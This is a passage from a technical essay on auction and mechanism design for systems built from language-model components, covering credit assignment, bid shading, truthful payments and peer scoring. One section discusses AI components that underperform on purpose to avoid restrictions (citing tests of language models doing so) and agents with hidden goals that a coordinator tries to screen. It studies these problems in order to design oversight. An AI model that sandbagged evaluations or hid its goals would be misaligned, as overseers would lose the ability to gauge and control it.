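The simplest test had one state and four operations, with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Chang and colleagues left out a random subset of components in each round so that even the weakest sometimes won and could learn what winning was worth. Second-price auctions with duplicates produced the bids closest to these four values and the best choices. Without duplicates, the bids were more spread out, because a component that wins comfortably doesn't have to learn its exact value. The wider spread did no harm in this test, which had only one step.

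Duplicating the components mattered in a chain of six states, where the system starts at one end and earns 0.8 only on reaching the other. In practice, duplicates don't fully equalize what the buyer pays and what the seller receives, because two bids drawn at random from the same network usually differ. Chang and colleagues therefore compared three versions of the payments. In the original version, the buyer pays the second-highest bid and the seller receives the highest. In the *credit-conserving* version, both amounts equal the second-highest bid. In the version modelled on the bucket brigade, both equal the highest.

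Under the original payments, the bids came close to the true values, but the component for moving left outbid the one for moving right, so the system could wander back and forth. This bubble appeared even with duplicates. Under the other two versions, bids fell almost to zero without duplicates. The credit-conserving version with duplicates produced the bids closest to the true values and learned the task fastest. Preventing the bubble therefore required changing the payments as well as adding duplicates.

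Another small experiment shows that the credit-conserving payments depend heavily on duplicate components. In state 1, component A can earn 0.5 by moving the system to state 2, where component B can earn 0.5 by moving it back. B can also earn 0.3 by keeping the system in state 1. Alternating is best and earns 0.5 per step. But in state 2, A's only operation leads to endless losses, so A bids 0 there and B wins without paying anything. A therefore receives nothing for moving the system to state 2, and in state 1 it bids only the 0.5 it earns immediately. B earns 0.3 by staying in state 1 and can then sell the state for the second-highest bid of 0.5, so it bids 0.8 (ignoring discounting) and wins every time. Both components bid exactly what winning is worth to them, yet the system earns only 0.3 per step. Adding a copy of B raises the price of state 2 to its full value, which gives A a reason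 to move the system there.

Two larger experiments used the credit-conserving version with duplicates. In the first, the components ran pre-trained policies for opening a door, reaching a green square and reaching a blue square. Chang and colleagues trained the market with a reward for reaching green, then moved the reward to blue. The market adapted considerably faster than a single controller that chose among the same three policies. In the second, the components rotated or shifted images of handwritten digits so that a fixed classifier could recognize them. Each of the 60,000 images could need one of two rotations and one of four shifts, making 480,000 possible inputs. The market averaged 0.933 out of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.014, so it learned to combine the operations correctly almost every time.

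A follow-up, *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), examined why markets adapt quickly. It trained systems on a sequence of three decisions and then changed only the last one. The market relearned the task 13.9 times more efficiently than proximal policy optimization, the standard algorithm that also trains the bidders. In the standard algorithm, an error at the last step also disturbed the two earlier decisions, which had been correct. This is a good reason to give each component its own learning signal, but it isn't evidence for truthful payments in particular. The paper notes that ordinary algorithms that learn from one step at a time could also avoid this interference if each decision had its own network.

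### When the components have owners

Duplicates are easy to create when one designer controls the whole system, but Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that they are a problem when the components belong to different firms. If two identical components bid truthfully, the winner pays what the work is worth to it and makes no profit, so its owner takes on risk without reward and may as well stay out of the market. No owner would supply a copy of its own component, since the copy would eliminate its profit, and owners will try to stop competitors from copying it.

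Gemp and colleagues therefore use components that compete but differ in cost and skill. They first tested a simulated market without competition, in which a completed translation is worth \$1. Translating French directly into English costs \$0.50, while going through Spanish costs \$0.02. Each language pair has only one component, so the Spanish text has a single buyer. The table shows the results under each auction rule, alongside the example with answerers worth 0.80 and 0.60.

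| Auction rule | Two answerers, worth 0.80 and 0.60 | One buyer for the Spanish text |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Buyer pays 0.60, seller receives 0.80 | Buyer pays 0, seller receives \$0.88 from the platform |
| Credit-conserving | Buyer pays 0.60, seller receives 0.60 | Buyer pays 0, seller receives 0 |
| First-price | Both amounts just over 0.60, if the better answerer knows its rival's value | Both amounts fall towards 0 |

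Under the second-price rule, the platform that runs the market has to add \$0.88 for a single step of a \$1 task. The other two rules need no subsidy, but the component that translates French into Spanish earns almost nothing and can't cover its costs. Once it goes bankrupt, the previous step has one fewer buyer, so its price may collapse too. In the simulation, the failure spread backwards until the whole market stopped working.

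Competition between similar components prevented this. When each language pair had several components, with costs within 50% of a base figure, work went through Spanish, the cheap route, under all three rules. Two of the four bidding methods did poorly with two components per pair, but all four methods succeeded with four components per pair.

Gemp and colleagues chose the first-price rule for the rest of their experiments. The winner pays its own bid, so a component can profit only by *shading* its bid, meaning bidding less than the work is worth to it. This rule gives up truthful bidding, but the market needs neither subsidies nor duplicates.

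Their case against the credit-conserving rule is weaker. They say it passes too little money back when competition is imperfect, but in the example a first-price auction passes back hardly any more. A classic result in auction theory is that the two rules produce the same average price when bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution. The credit-conserving rule also gives buyers a reason to bid truthfully within each auction. The experiments couldn't show whether components would learn to do so, because Gemp and colleagues fixed the bids at the components' own estimates under both second-price rules.

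A better argument for first-price auctions is that the second-highest bid is easy to fake. Under the credit-conserving rule, the retriever could enter the answerers' auction and bid 0.79, raising the price of its own document from 0.60 to 0.79. In a first-price auction, a losing bid doesn't change what the winner pays, and the winner doesn't have to trust the platform to report someone else's bid correctly.

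### Markets of language models

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Baum's Hayek system with language-model agents that share one model but have different prompts. Each agent has a bid and a store of wealth. Gemp and colleagues object that these agents aren't economic actors because they don't adjust their participation to make more money. In their own markets, a small trained network bids on behalf of each language model, which only does the work and doesn't learn. The network estimates what the next buyer will pay, subtracts the model's running costs, and multiplies the result by a learned shading factor.

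In their News Market, eight publisher agents search four separate collections of invented documents, with two competing over each. A sales agent writes the final answer. All nine agents use Google's small Gemini-3.5-flash-lite model. The market answered 73.4% of questions correctly, compared with 48.4% for a single controller using the same model and 78.8% for one using the larger Gemini-3.1-pro-preview. It cost about a tenth as much as the larger model, and the active agents made a profit.

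The gain was smaller on two other benchmarks. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, the market scored 85.0% and the single controller with the same model scored 84.8%, but the market cost about eight times as much. On Omni-MATH, which consists of olympiad problems, agents bid to write, check, revise or submit a solution. This market scored 74.8%, compared with 72.6% for a prompted controller that decided when to revise.

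It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from the auctions. In all three markets, a separate language model first assesses the work so far. In the News Market and HotpotQA, it scores each agent from 0 to 10 on how useful it would be next, and the bidding networks receive little other input. The News Market's instructions require a score of 0 or 1 for the sales agent until the necessary facts are available. A coordinator could pick the agent with the highest score without an auction, but Gemp and colleagues don't report how that would compare with the auctions.

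### What shaded bids cost

Shading leads to a bad choice only if the best component shades so much that a weaker one outbids it. Suppose the answerer worth 0.80 expects its rival to be weak on most questions and bids 0.50. If the rival is worth 0.60 on this question, it may bid 0.55 and win, and the system gets 0.20 less value than it could have.

Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) calculate how large such losses can get in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*. They consider a single auction for the right to answer a user's prompt, in which a component's value is its expected reward minus its costs. At any equilibrium, the winner's value averages at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best component's value. If the components' values are independent, the guarantee rises to $1-1/e^2$, or about 86%.

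It also rises when the best component has a close rival. If at least two components are always worth a fraction $\alpha$ of the average best value, the guarantee becomes

$$1 - \frac{1}{e} + \frac{\alpha}{e}.$$

Competition between these two keeps the winning bid at or above $\alpha$ times the average best value, and the winner must be worth at least its bid. The equilibrium then secures at least 63% of any value above that floor, so the guarantee is 82% when $\alpha$ is one half. The guarantee weakens quickly if the rival is unreliable. If two components reach 90% of the average best value on only nine prompts out of ten, it drops back to about 63%. Four such components raise it to 74%, and sixteen raise it to 84%.

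Losses were much smaller in a simulated market. Trivedi and colleagues took the recorded answers of 110 language models to more than 30,000 prompts, estimated each model's value for each prompt, and computed approximate equilibria. The auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible total, and 98.8% at an equilibrium chosen to be as bad as possible. Sending each type of prompt to the model with the best average for that type achieved 89.4%.

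The loss grew when one model had no close rival. Among four similar models, the winner shaded its bid by 12.3% on average and the auction lost 0.4% of the possible value. With one strong model and three weak ones, shading rose to 29.1% and the loss to 5.1%. Replacing a weak model with a second strong one reduced the loss to 0.8%. These figures again come from deliberately bad equilibria, so the loss from giving up truthful bidding looks modest in a single auction with reasonable competition. But the simulation assumes that each model has an accurate estimate of its own value, and language models often estimate their chances poorly.

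Gemp and colleagues cite this result in support of their first-price markets, but it doesn't cover auctions in sequence. In a single auction, shading is harmless if everybody shades by the same proportion, because the order of the bids stays the same. In a sequence, the shaded bid at one step becomes the seller's income at the step before. If the better answerer shades its bid by 29.1%, the retriever earns 0.57 for the document instead of 0.80. Answering directly is worth 0.70, so the direct answerer can outbid the retriever, and the system takes the worse plan. It then gets a reward of 0.70 instead of 0.80, a loss of an eighth, even though each auction chose the component with the most to gain.

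Bid shading compounds with every sale. If each buyer shades its bid by 12.3%, a component three sales before the end receives only 67% of the final reward, and at 29.1% it receives 36%. This biases first-price markets towards short plans, in addition to any loss within the individual auctions.

Gemp and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Bidders they trained with proximal policy optimization bid too low. In the News Market, the agents took 1.85 steps per question instead of 3.12, and accuracy was 40.0% instead of 73.4%. On HotpotQA, they took 1.65 steps instead of 2.37, and accuracy fell from 85.0% to 58.0%. The low bids came from a weakness of the learning algorithm rather than from sensible bid shading, so these figures overstate the harm for competent bidders. But they suggest that a sequence of auctions is much more sensitive to low bids than the single-auction results imply.

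The coordinator also loses information when components shade their bids. A truthful bid equals what the component expects the work to be worth, and the coordinator could use that value to decide whether a task is worth starting or whether a person should check the answer. A shaded bid gives only a lower limit on that value, and the coordinator can't simply scale it up, because the amount of shading depends on the competition the bidder expects.

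Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the platform enter a component of its own, announce what the work is worth to that component, and always bid that amount. Other bidders then have to beat it. If the platform's component is worth 80% as much as the best one on average, the guarantee for a single auction rises from 63% to about 93%. This could also stop prices from collapsing in a sequence of auctions. If the platform had its own translator and the Spanish text was worth \$0.70 to it, a lone outside buyer would have to bid at least \$0.70, and the component that produced the text would get paid.

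## What if a component misstates its costs or hides what it can do?

In a market for unfinished work, components bid what the work is worth to them. By contrast, a firm that supplies a language model to someone else's system often has reason to hide what the job will cost it. The coordinator is then the buyer and can hold a *reverse auction*, in which providers state their costs and the lowest stated cost usually wins.

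Suppose provider X can do a job at a cost of 3 and provider Y at a cost of 5. If the coordinator pays the winner its stated cost, X gains by overstating its cost, up to just under 5. The coordinator can instead pay the winner the highest cost it could have stated and still won. X then receives 5 whether it states 3 or 4.90, for a profit of 2. If it states 6, it loses the job and that profit. Y could win by stating 2, but it would receive 3 for work that costs it 5.

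For payments to keep providers truthful, a provider must never lose a job by stating a lower cost, though the lowest stated cost doesn't always have to win. Suppose the coordinator distrusts low offers and rejects any stated cost under 2.50. A provider with a cost of 2 would then state 3, and no payment could prevent this, because any payment that makes the job worth taking at a cost of 3 makes it even more attractive at a cost of 2.

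If the coordinator can give a provider more or less work, the same condition requires that the workload $q(b)$ never rises with the stated unit cost $b$. The payment that makes honesty a dominant strategy is

$$p(b) = b\,q(b) + \int_b^{d} q(z)\,dz,$$

where $d$ is the highest unit cost the provider could have. The first term covers the stated cost. The second raises the price of each unit of work to the highest stated cost at which the provider would have kept that unit. For X it adds 2 to the stated 3.

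### Buying a whole workflow

*Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* applies this payment to linked tasks in a mechanism called STAR. The links complicate the choice of provider because a new provider has to process context that the previous one may have cached.

Suppose an expensive model, which costs 10 per unit of work, has to plan a code change and check it afterwards. Either this model or a cheaper one can make the edit, which takes one unit of work. If the cheaper model makes it, that model must first read 0.2 units of context, and the expensive model must read another 0.2 units when it takes over again. Switching saves 10 on the edit and adds 2 for the expensive model's extra reading, so it is worthwhile if the cheaper model's 1.2 units cost less than 8 in total, or about 6.67 per unit. STAR pays the cheaper model 8 for any stated unit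 cost below this limit.

Honesty is a dominant strategy because STAR finds the assignment with the lowest total cost exactly. If a provider raises its stated cost, each assignment becomes more expensive in proportion to the work it gives that provider, so STAR can only switch to assignments that give the provider less work. This holds even if the switch reassigns several tasks at once. An approximate search might not have this property.

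An honest provider also never loses money. But STAR pays a high price to a provider without competitors. The expensive model keeps its planning and checking work whatever cost it reports, so STAR pays for that work at the top of the model's possible cost range, regardless of the actual cost.

STAR reduces what the user can expect to pay by using what it knows about each provider's likely costs. It ranks providers by *virtual cost*,

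$$\phi(c) = c + \frac{F(c)}{f(c)},$$

where $F(c)$ is the probability that the provider's cost is at most $c$, and $f(c)$ is the probability density at $c$. If all costs in a range starting at $a$ are equally likely, this is $2c-a$. Suppose X's range is 1 to 9 and Y's is 4 to 9. With costs of 3 and 5, their virtual costs are 5 and 6, so X still wins. But it would now lose the job by stating more than 3.50, so it receives 3.50 instead of 5. The disadvantage is that if X's cost were 4, its virtual cost would be 7 and Y would win, although X could do the job for less.

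No other deterministic mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy and covers honest providers' costs has a lower expected payment, provided that costs are independent, their assumed distributions are correct, and virtual costs never fall as actual costs rise. If the distributions are wrong, honesty is still dominant, and the only risk is losing some or all of the saving.

The experiments compared STAR with the same payment rule applied to plain stated costs, using invented workflows and five simulated providers. When each provider's costs were spread evenly over its range, STAR reduced payments by 1.49% to 3.34%, and the saving was clearly above zero in only 2 of 24 workflow structures. It saved about 10% when the cost distributions differed mildly in shape, and 22% to 31% when they differed strongly. In each case, 22 of the 24 structures gave the same percentage, so they are closer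 to one repeated test than to 24 separate ones. A larger run with 1,000 sets of costs and strongly differing distributions found a 30% saving, which did not change when the assumed shapes were wrong by up to about a fifth. In that run, the work itself cost 18% more, but the providers' profits fell by three-quarters.

The simulated providers were honest, so these figures show what the user would pay if real providers were too. STAR also assumes that only each provider's unit cost is hidden from the coordinator, which must know in advance how much work each task involves and which providers can do it.

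### Providers that estimate their own success

*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* drops the assumption that the coordinator knows who can do the job. (*IEMAS* (2026), an auction between clients and language-model agents, instead has the platform predict performance.) Each provider states its chance of success $\hat p$ and its cost $\hat c$. The coordinator computes the score $V\hat p-\hat c$, where $V$ is the value of a successful answer, and picks the highest score if it is positive. After an automatic evaluator has accepted or rejected the answer, the winner receives

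$$V\tilde\mu - H,$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and $H$ is the runner-up's score, or zero if that is higher.

In the simulated market, $V$ is 20. The best provider has a cost of 13.80 and a 95% chance of success, for a score of 5.25, and the runner-up scores 4.81. The winner receives 15.19 if the evaluator accepts its answer and pays 4.81 if it doesn't. If the evaluator is accurate, the winner makes an average profit of 0.44 but loses 18.61 on about one job in twenty. Providers would need to deposit money to cover these losses. The proofs don't extend to versions that limit penalties or rule out negative payments.

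The guarantee applies only to the score. The winner could state a 100% chance of success and a cost of 14.75, and its score would still be 5.25. The auction picks the same provider either way, but the coordinator can't rely on the stated chance of success.

The evaluator makes mistakes, and providers can only guess how it will judge their answers. A provider therefore does best by basing its score on the chance that the evaluator will accept its answer, which may differ from the chance that the answer is right. Providers also gain by training their models to produce answers the evaluator will accept.

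With this score, honesty is a dominant strategy if rivals' scores tell a provider nothing new about its own chance of acceptance. That condition is doubtful when all providers face the same question, because low scores from rivals are evidence that the question is hard. If rivals' scores can shift a provider's estimate by at most $\delta$, the provider can gain at most $V\delta$ by misreporting. Even when $\delta$ is only 0.05, that limit is 1, more than twice the winner's average profit.

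The value lost to noise is also limited to at most $2VL$ times the sum of the two errors, where $L$ is the steepest rate at which a provider's chance of success changes with its ability margin (its ability minus the task's difficulty). This limit is loose. In the simulated market it is 10 times the summed error, so if the evaluator's and the providers' errors are each 0.5 on the ability scale, the limit is 10, although the best and worst providers' scores differ by only 6.70.

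A second test used recorded answers from 11 language models on six benchmarks. Each model's bids came from a small network trained to predict that model's success. The auction achieved the best average quality over a shared range of costs on every benchmark, but its lead over the best centralised router ranged from 0.0003 to 0.030 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the networks could also use results on ten similar past questions, quality rose by a further 0.002 to 0.019, though a centralised router could use those results too. The networks didn't bid strategically, so the test measured how well the system routes questions but not its incentives.

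### Ability that a component can hide but not fake

A provider in these auctions wins work by looking capable. But a component may benefit from looking less capable than it is if the coordinator restricts the most capable components. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) cites tests in which language models scored worse after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or to the removal of a skill.

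In their framework, the coordinator doesn't know what a component wants, what it can do or how much it knows. A report can be any behaviour that the coordinator observes before deployment, including a test score. The framework assumes that an able component can fail a test on purpose, but that a less able one can't pass a test beyond its ability. The second assumption is plausible for many tests but not all, because a component may have seen the answers in training, or a firm's agent could secretly call a better model.

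After the component reports, the coordinator recommends a plan and sets a reward for each action, and it may forbid some actions. The component then receives any further private information and acts. It can therefore cheat twice, first by understating its ability and then by ignoring the plan meant for a weaker component.

Bergemann and colleagues prove a *revelation principle* for this setting. If a mechanism with one round of communication can achieve an outcome at an equilibrium, the coordinator can achieve the same outcome with a mechanism in which the component truthfully reports its aims, abilities and information, then follows the recommended plan. To do this, the coordinator works out how a component of the reported kind would have acted in the original mechanism and recommends that. A false report then has the same effect as imitating another kind of component in the original mechanism,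 which would not have benefited the component. The designer therefore only has to consider these simple mechanisms.

The coordinator must next find which plans it can support with rewards that depend only on the report and the action. Suppose a component inspects a software patch, and the coordinator wants it to install the patch if it looks safe and hold it back if it looks risky. If the component values installing the patch over holding it back by 4 when it looks safe and by 2 when it looks risky, a charge of 3 for installing produces this behaviour. If those values are reversed, no charge works, because it would have to be at most 2 for the component to install a safe patch and at least 4 for it to hold back a risky one.

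The general condition for rewards to support a plan is *cyclical monotonicity*. It concerns any loop of signals that the component might receive, and what the component would gain, before rewards, if it responded to each signal with the action intended for the next. If these gains add up to more than zero, no rewards can support the plan, because the changes in reward cancel out around the loop. In the second version of the example, the component loses 2 by holding back a safe patch and gains 4 by installing a risky one, so the total is 2 and the plan fails.

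The condition is *nested* because it must hold first for the actions that follow each report and then for the reports themselves. At the second level, each component compares its own rewards and permitted actions with those it could get by imitating another. For a loop of two stated costs, this second condition is the rule that a lower stated cost never loses the job. Loops can only run through reports that a component's abilities can support, so two components can't form a loop if the abler one can imitate the weaker one but not the reverse.

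### When underperforming pays

Bergemann and colleagues apply the framework to a component that chooses a number, such as how much to spend on a task. The right amount is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the component observes it. The component wants to spend a fixed amount $b$, its bias, above the right amount, and its ability limits how much it can spend. The coordinator tests the component and then sets a spending cap. If the coordinator knew the bias, it would set the cap at $1-b$ for a component able to spend that much.

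When abler components are less biased, the coordinator can use a test to screen components and do as well as if it had known everything. It gives the abler components looser caps, so they have no reason to fail the test on purpose, and the weaker, more biased components can't pass it.

Testing components for ability doesn't help the coordinator when abler components are more biased. Suppose one component has an ability of 0.90 and a bias of 0.26, and another has an ability of 1 and a bias of 0.30. The coordinator would like to set caps of 0.74 and 0.70 respectively, but the abler component would then underperform on the test to get the looser cap. The coordinator therefore does best to ignore the test and set one cap for both, about 0.72 if the two types are equally common.

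The futility depends on the coordinator having nothing to offer except permissions. If it can also pay rewards, the paper's general condition implies that it can separate these two components, because the weaker one can't imitate the abler one. The tighter cap leaves the abler component worse off by about 0.0135, so a bonus of 0.014 for passing the harder test is enough to make it reveal its ability. The weaker component can't pass that test. The coordinator could also charge $2b$ per unit spent, which would cancel the bias and lead the component to choose the right amount.

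This assumes that the coordinator knows how bias changes with ability and that the component values rewards at a known rate. Nobody has a reliable curve relating a model's ability to its bias. If bias rises and then falls with ability, the best policy is to give components across a range of intermediate ability the same cap and allow more freedom only to those that prove they are very able.

### Checking components against one another

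With several components, the coordinator can use what each one believes about the others. Bergemann and colleagues illustrate this with two components and a hidden state, such as whether a software change is safe. Safe and unsafe changes are equally common. Exactly one component receives a warning if the change is unsafe, and neither does if it is safe. Both components always prefer to approve, but the coordinator wants approval only when neither has received a warning.

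A component that has seen a warning is certain that the other hasn't, while one that hasn't seen a warning gives a probability of 2/3 that the other hasn't either. Each report therefore implies a forecast of the other component's report, which the coordinator can pay for with a proper scoring rule. A component that has seen a warning has an expected score of 1 if it reports the warning and 7/9 if it hides it. One that hasn't seen a warning has an expected score of 5/9 if it reports truthfully and 1/3 if it raises a false alarm. Reporting truthfully raises the expected score by 2/9 in both cases. The coordinator also subtracts whatever the component gains from approving and allows only the action the coordinator wants.

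If rewards are free and unbounded, and every type of component has different beliefs about the others, the coordinator can bring about any outcome the components can carry out. Let $M$ be the most a component can gain by lying about its aims or abilities, and $\delta$ the smallest squared distance between two types' beliefs. A lie reduces the component's expected reward by at least $\delta$ times the weight on the score, so a weight of $M/\delta$ is enough to deter it.

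Bergemann and colleagues present this as a benchmark that shows why peer scoring can work, in the spirit of a 1988 result by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean. Crémer and McLean proved that a seller can take all of the buyers' gains if the buyers' private values are suitably correlated. Such results depend on fine details of what participants believe, and Bergemann and colleagues suggest looking for mechanisms that rely less on those details.

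The required weight can be very large. If two types' probabilities for a peer's report differ by only 0.01, $\delta$ is 0.0002, and deterring a misreport that gains 1 takes a weight of 5,000. A designer can write any number into a training objective, but rewards of that size can make training unstable. An outside firm won't accept monetary stakes that large, and it can't pay an infinite fine for a forbidden action.

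The assumption of different beliefs is least likely to hold where it is most needed. Two coding agents trained on the same data might differ only in that one has a hidden goal of getting every change approved. If they hold the same beliefs about their peers, any given report has the same expected score for both, so the score can't distinguish them however heavily it is weighted.

The coordinator must also know which beliefs go with which aims and abilities. It could calculate this in the example because the warnings followed a known rule, but nobody has a table of these matches for language models. In its general form, the reward also depends on the true state, so the coordinator may need to learn the state before it can calculate the reward. If it can learn the state, it could often score the components' reports directly against it.

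Finally, honest reporting is only one of the equilibria. In the warning example, one component could always report a warning and the other could always report no warning, whatever they see. Neither would gain by changing its report, and the coordinator would never approve anything. The component that always reports a warning would score 1, compared with an average of 2/3 when both are honest.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, avoid the need for a table of beliefs. They have a separate language model, called the expert, predict one model's answer with and without seeing another's. A model earns more when its answer makes the other's easier to predict:

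$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t),$$

where $A_s$ is the answer of the model earning the score and $A_t$ is the answer that the expert predicts. If everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any participant more on average. That gives components a reason to settle on the honest equilibrium, which is missing in the warning example.

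If participants start with different beliefs, honesty is only approximately optimal, and only in a large and varied group. For a four-option question with fairly modest differences in belief (both variability constants in the theorem equal to 1), the theorem needs about 1,500 participants and as many experts to guarantee, with 95% probability, that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying.

The training experiment used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, far fewer than the proof requires. Qiu and colleagues ranked answers by their peer scores and trained on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. This recovered most of the truthfulness the model had lost through deliberately harmful training, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge model with 7 billion parameters. So peer scores can be a useful training signal well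 outside the conditions of the proof. But the experiment used the scores to select training answers, and didn't test whether a component that understood the scoring rule would find a way to exploit it.

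## Does truthfulness need utility that can be transferred?

Most of the payment rules so far rely on quasi-linear utility, in which a component subtracts its payment from the value of the outcome. People often treat this as the same thing as transferable utility, but there are three separate assumptions here:

- The component responds to payment at all.
- Its trade-off between outcomes and payment is stable, so the extra amount it would pay for a better outcome doesn't depend on how much it is already paying.
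- A unit of payment is worth the same to every component.

Truthfulness doesn't need transferable utility in the strict sense, which only assumes that a unit of payment is worth the same to every component. Truthfulness suffers much more if a component ignores payment or has no stable trade-off between payment and outcomes. In that case, with three or more possible outcomes, the only truthful rule may be to let one component decide.

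### When a unit of payment means different things

Suppose the three components that share a robot value rooms A and B at (4, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 2). Payments have only half weight in component 1's utility, perhaps because its designer multiplied every penalty in its training objective by 0.5. If the robot drives to A and component 1 pays $z$, the component's utility is $4 - z/2$. Its *willingness to pay* for A is therefore 8, the payment that reduces this utility to 0, which is what it gets from B without paying.

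If the coordinator runs VCG on willingness to pay, A totals 8 and B totals 5, so the robot drives to A, and no component gains by misreporting. Component 1 pays 5, which lowers its utility by only 2.5 and leaves it 1.5 ahead. If it reported less than 5, it would get nothing. To send the robot to B, component 2 would have to pay 6 or component 3 would have to pay 5, and B is worth less than that to each of them.

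But on the original scale, A is worth 4 and B is worth 5. If the designer wrote the task rewards in a common unit and wanted the highest total, the robot went to the wrong room. The reports are truthful, but their sum no longer measures what the designer intended. Asking component 1 to report its original value of 4 wouldn't help, because it would gain by reporting 8.

Nehama (2019), in *Almost Quasi-linear Utilities in Disguise*, argues that many accounts of VCG wrongly attribute its success to transferable utility. VCG needs only the power to fine each participant on a continuous scale, and the scale can differ between participants. This follows from the proof for Groves payments, in which each component compares its own value with its own charge. The other components' reports enter that charge only as numbers. The coordinator could therefore charge one component in training reward, another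 in dollars and a third in computing time, at any fixed exchange rates. Changing the rates can change which outcome is chosen, but each component still does best by reporting truthfully.

Nobody has to receive the payments either. *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (Blanchard and Jaillet, 2024) mentions research on "money burning", in which a planner can charge participants but can't pass the money on. Deductions from a training reward work the same way. In the robot example, whether A is a bad choice depends on whether anyone receives the payment. If component 1's payment of 5 were money and went to the other two, they could be as well off as in room B, and component 1 would still be 1.5 ahead. If the payment is a deduction in training, nobody gets the 5, and the total task value falls from 5 to 4.

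A designer who knows about the half strength can correct for it by giving component 1 less weight. Roberts's theorem, mentioned earlier, leaves the designer little other freedom. With quasi-linear utility, at least three outcomes and unrestricted values, a deterministic rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy and lets every outcome win must choose the outcome $x$ that maximises

$$\sum_i k_i\, v_i(x) + C_x,$$

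where the weights $k_i$ are fixed and non-negative, and each $C_x$ is a fixed bonus or penalty for an outcome. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, show that the bonuses disappear if the rule has to treat all outcomes alike. Their version also covers components whose values lie within a limited range, such as between −1 and 1, so bounding the task rewards doesn't open up other truthful rules of this kind.

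The designer can give component 1's willingness to pay a weight of one half. A's total is then 4, and the robot drives to B. Component 1 would now have to pay 10 for A, more than the 8 it is willing to pay, so reporting truthfully is still its best option.

The coordinator can't learn the right weight from the component's choices, though. A component with utility $4 - z/2$ and one with utility $8 - z$ rank every combination of room and payment in the same order, so they behave identically. The coordinator has to get the weight from another source, such as the training code. A coordinator that buys from outside firms has no such source.

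An unknown exchange rate does more harm to rules that deduct a component's stake in being selected. Zhou and colleagues assume that the benefit of selection and the payment are in the same units. Suppose instead that selection gives a component a larger query quota, which it values at 1, and that the coordinator deducts 1 credit, which the component values at only 1/2. The deduction then cancels only half of the stake. The Brier score also counts for half as much, so the component still gains by exaggerating whenever that gets it selected. Pivot charges avoid this problem because the component reports its value in units of payment.

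### When payment has no effect

If components ignore payment, they care only about which outcome the coordinator chooses, so their reports are effectively votes. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies again because payments can't be used to get around it. When there are three or more possible outcomes and components can rank them in any order, the only deterministic truthful rule is a dictatorship, in which one component always gets its favourite.

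The reason is easiest to see with two components. Once component 1's report is fixed, the outcomes that component 2 can still bring about are its menu. A truthful rule must give component 2 its favourite outcome from that menu. One can also show that the menu depends only on component 1's top choice, and that the rule must choose an outcome that both components rank first.

Now suppose that when component 1 ranks A first, component 2's menu is A and B but not C. Suppose also that component 1 prefers A to C and C to B, while component 2 prefers C to B and B to A. Component 2 gets B, which is component 1's worst outcome. If component 1 had falsely ranked C first, the outcome would have been C, so component 1 gains by lying. The menu must therefore contain either a single outcome, so that component 1 decides, or all of them, so that component 2 decides.

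With only two outcomes, a majority vote is truthful and has no dictator. In the robot example, components 2 and 3 would outvote component 1. But the result doesn't depend on how much each room is worth to each component, so it would be the same even if A were worth 400 to component 1.

When a coordinator has a single slot to give away and can't charge for it, every component that wants the slot exaggerates, as the six agents do in the opening example. Blanchard and Jaillet point out that the coordinator can then learn from the reports only whether the slot's value to each component is positive, zero or negative.

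Other participants respond only slightly to payment. *Mechanism Design for Value Maximizers* (2016) models bidders that maximise the value they get and barely respond to price, which matches accounts of how companies bid in practice. The paper leaves open whether Roberts's theorem has a counterpart for such bidders.

A component that ignores payment may still report truthfully, for example because its designer trained it to be honest. But the payments then add nothing to the guarantee of truthfulness.

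### When the trade-off is unstable

Payments help because they replace the menu with a price list. Under any deterministic mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy, each component faces a price for every outcome, and its report can't change those prices. The coordinator must find an outcome that every component likes best at the prices it faces. VCG does this in the half-strength example. Component 1 faces a price of 5 for A and 0 for B, component 2 faces 0 for A and 6 for B, and component 3 faces 0 for A and 5 for B. At these prices, all three prefer A.

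Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, worked out how stable the trade-off has to be for this to remain possible. Let $u_a(z)$ be a component's utility from outcome $a$ when it pays $z$, and let $p_a$ be its willingness to pay for $a$. Its utility is *parallel* if, for any two outcomes where $a$ is at least as good as $b$ when both are free,

$$u_a(z + p_a - p_b) = u_b(z) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } p_b.$$

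In words, the component will pay the same premium for $a$ over $b$ whatever it is charged for $b$. Utility can fall along a curve as the payment rises, as long as the curves for different outcomes are sideways shifts of each other over the relevant range. Quasi-linear utility is parallel, and so is the utility of the component for which all payments count half. If every component has parallel utility, VCG is truthful when it uses their willingness to pay.

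An example with three rooms shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose rooms A, B and C are worth 8, 4 and 0 to component 1. The first 4 units it pays count in full against its utility, and any further units count half. Component 1 will then pay up to 4 more for A than for B when B is free, but up to 8 more (12 in total) when B costs 4. The table shows the VCG prices component 1 faces under two possible sets of values for component 2, the only other component.

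| Component 2's values for A, B, C | Component 1's prices | Component 1's utility at those prices | Component 1's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 0 | 5, 0, 5 | 3.5, 4, −4.5 | B |
| 0, 6, 9 | 9, 3, 0 | 1.5, 1, 0 | A |

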